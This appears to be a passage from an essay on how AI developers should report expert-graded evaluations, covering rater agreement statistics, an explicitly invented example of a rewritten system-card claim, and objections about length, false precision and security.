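| What they saw: instructions, materials, time, other people's or an AI's verdicts | Raters agreed more after they had all seen the same AI score |
| Whether they were blind to the source, and whether they could guess it | Three "blind" evaluators could all recognise ChatGPT's answers |
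| How many judged each item, and how the project combined their verdicts | With two graders, as in most HealthBench cases, a split shows no majority |
| Raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance | HealthBench's 77.5% agreement is a kappa of only about 0.36 |
| What could have proved them wrong | Reviewers' high opinion of AI research ideas fell once people had tried the ideas |
| Conflicts of interest, including pay and rights to edit | Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report |
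| The model's version and the date of the test | The laboratory novices used models from the summer of 2025 |

A report needs both measures of agreement because either can mislead alone. In *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, three judges assessed whether software projects had clear and explicit instructions. They gave the same rating 75 times out of 76, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. The arithmetic is correct. If someone draws two of the 76 ratings at random, the chance that one of them is the odd one out is 2/76. If someone instead draws a rating and then another rating of the same project, the chance of a mismatch is also 2/76. Alpha is therefore

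1 − (2/76) / (2/76) = 0.

A single dissent always gives this result, however many ratings there are. The projects were so alike that we can't tell from the ratings whether the judges would recognise a bad one, but the judges were not guessing. *AgentStripes* labels any measure with an alpha below 0.667 "experimental" and prints the counts, so readers can work out what happened.

Projects that settle disagreements with a single verdict can still publish each reviewer's original rating. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), three reviewers rated the validity of each study, and a table lists all three ratings beside the consensus. The reviewers agree in most rows, but they gave three different ratings to one study of strategic deception. The table shows "0/3" next to that consensus, so readers can see that it is weaker than those around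 it.

### One claim rewritten

A system card might include the sentence "Experts found the model's advice to be at professional level." The statement below, including all its numbers, is invented to show how the same claim could look with the eight items filled in.

> *This example is invented.* In May 2026 we tested whether Model X (version of 3 March 2026, without web search) answers patients' written questions as well as family doctors do. We developed the model and paid for the test. We drew 200 questions at random from a clinic's archive and asked family doctors to answer each in 15 minutes. Twelve other family doctors, recruited through their professional association and paid by the hour, then judged whether each answer was safe and complete enough to send. They saw the question and one answer, without its source, but guessed the source correctly 64% of the time. Three judged each answer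 without conferring, and the majority decided. The judges passed 156 of the model's answers (78%) and 164 of the doctors' (82%), which put the model 4 points behind, with a 95% interval from 12 points behind to 4 ahead. All three judges passed 124 of the model's answers, and pairs of judges agreed on the model's answers 83% of the time (kappa 0.52). The judges also passed four of 20 extra answers in which we had planted a dangerous error. We had registered in advance that we would not claim similar quality if the interval included a gap of more than 15 points. We think there is about an 80% chance that a repeat with new questions and new judges would find a gap of less than 10 points. We have only moderate confidence in this estimate because all the judges came from one country. We have low confidence that patients would fare equally well, because we did not follow any. A trial that measured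 patients' health could change our view.

The revised wording omits "professional level" because the phrase covered two claims that deserve different levels of confidence: that doctors rate the answers about as highly as their colleagues', and that the advice works as well for patients. The planted errors also show that a pass from this panel does not guarantee safety. The registered margin matters a great deal because the same results would not have supported the claim with a margin of 10 points instead of 15. A developer who set the margin after seeing the results could therefore have decided whether they supported the claim.

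### Objections

The rewritten claim is more than twenty times as long as the original. Developers often write their reports under commercial pressure, and a system card with 30 such statements would be tedious to write and read. McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, and they offer a three-page template. A report's summary could also give one sentence and a level of confidence, with the details in an appendix. The longer version is worth writing mainly for claims that affect a decision, and STREAM similarly calls for less detail on tests that contribute little to the safety assessment.

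A more serious worry is that numbers make a guess look like a measurement. Intelligence agencies have argued about this for decades. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to an article published by the CIA. But vague words can also mislead, because they can hide disagreement. In 1951 a group of American analysts all approved a warning of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, the deputy head of their office, asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

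The objection about false precision also applies only to the 80% in the rewritten claim, which is a judgement and might be more honest as a range, such as 70% to 90%. The "156 of 200" is a count, so its precision is justified. If somebody will later score a forecast, a number at least lets readers find out how good the forecaster is. A wide range with the reasons for it may be the best anyone can offer for the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

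Developers could also fill in the checklist with stock phrases, such as "qualified experts graded the answers under a rigorous process". STREAM tries to prevent this by asking for specific facts, such as how many people graded each answer, which are harder to be vague about. The checklist may still just produce longer boilerplate unless someone outside the company reads the entries and objects to the empty ones, as the raters of intelligence reports are meant to do.

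Security concerns restrict disclosure most in the cases that depend most heavily on expert judgement. A test question about making a virus more dangerous could help an attacker, and so could a full account of how testers got a model to answer it. STREAM allows developers to black out the sensitive parts, or to give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that confirms in the report what it saw. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for commercially valuable details. Readers then have to trust the independent body, which needs enough access to judge and enough freedom to complain in public.

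Much of the shorter list poses no security risk. The number of graders, their employers, whether they graded blind and how often they agreed would not help anyone make a weapon. A developer that has good reason to withhold a dangerous question can still publish these details, and security would not explain leaving them out.
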